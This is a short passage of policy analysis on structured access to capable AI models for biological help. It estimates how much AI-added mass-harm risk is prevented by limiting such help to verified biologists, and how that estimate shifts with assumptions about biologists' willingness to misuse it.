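Who should have access to a capable model depends on how willing different groups are, relative to each other, to cause mass harm. One of the safeguards Righetti mentions is structured access, in which a developer restricts what different users can do. Suppose a developer gave dangerous biological help only to verified biologists with doctorates, and the restriction worked perfectly. At his rates, this would prevent 88 percent of the risk that AI adds. It would prevent about 99 percent if biologists were as peaceful as everyone else, but only 42 percent if they were ten times more willing to cause mass harm than he assumes. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get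 around verification and monitoring. Verified access is therefore a good policy at most plausible rates, but the case for also monitoring verified users depends on how willing biologists are to misuse what they know.
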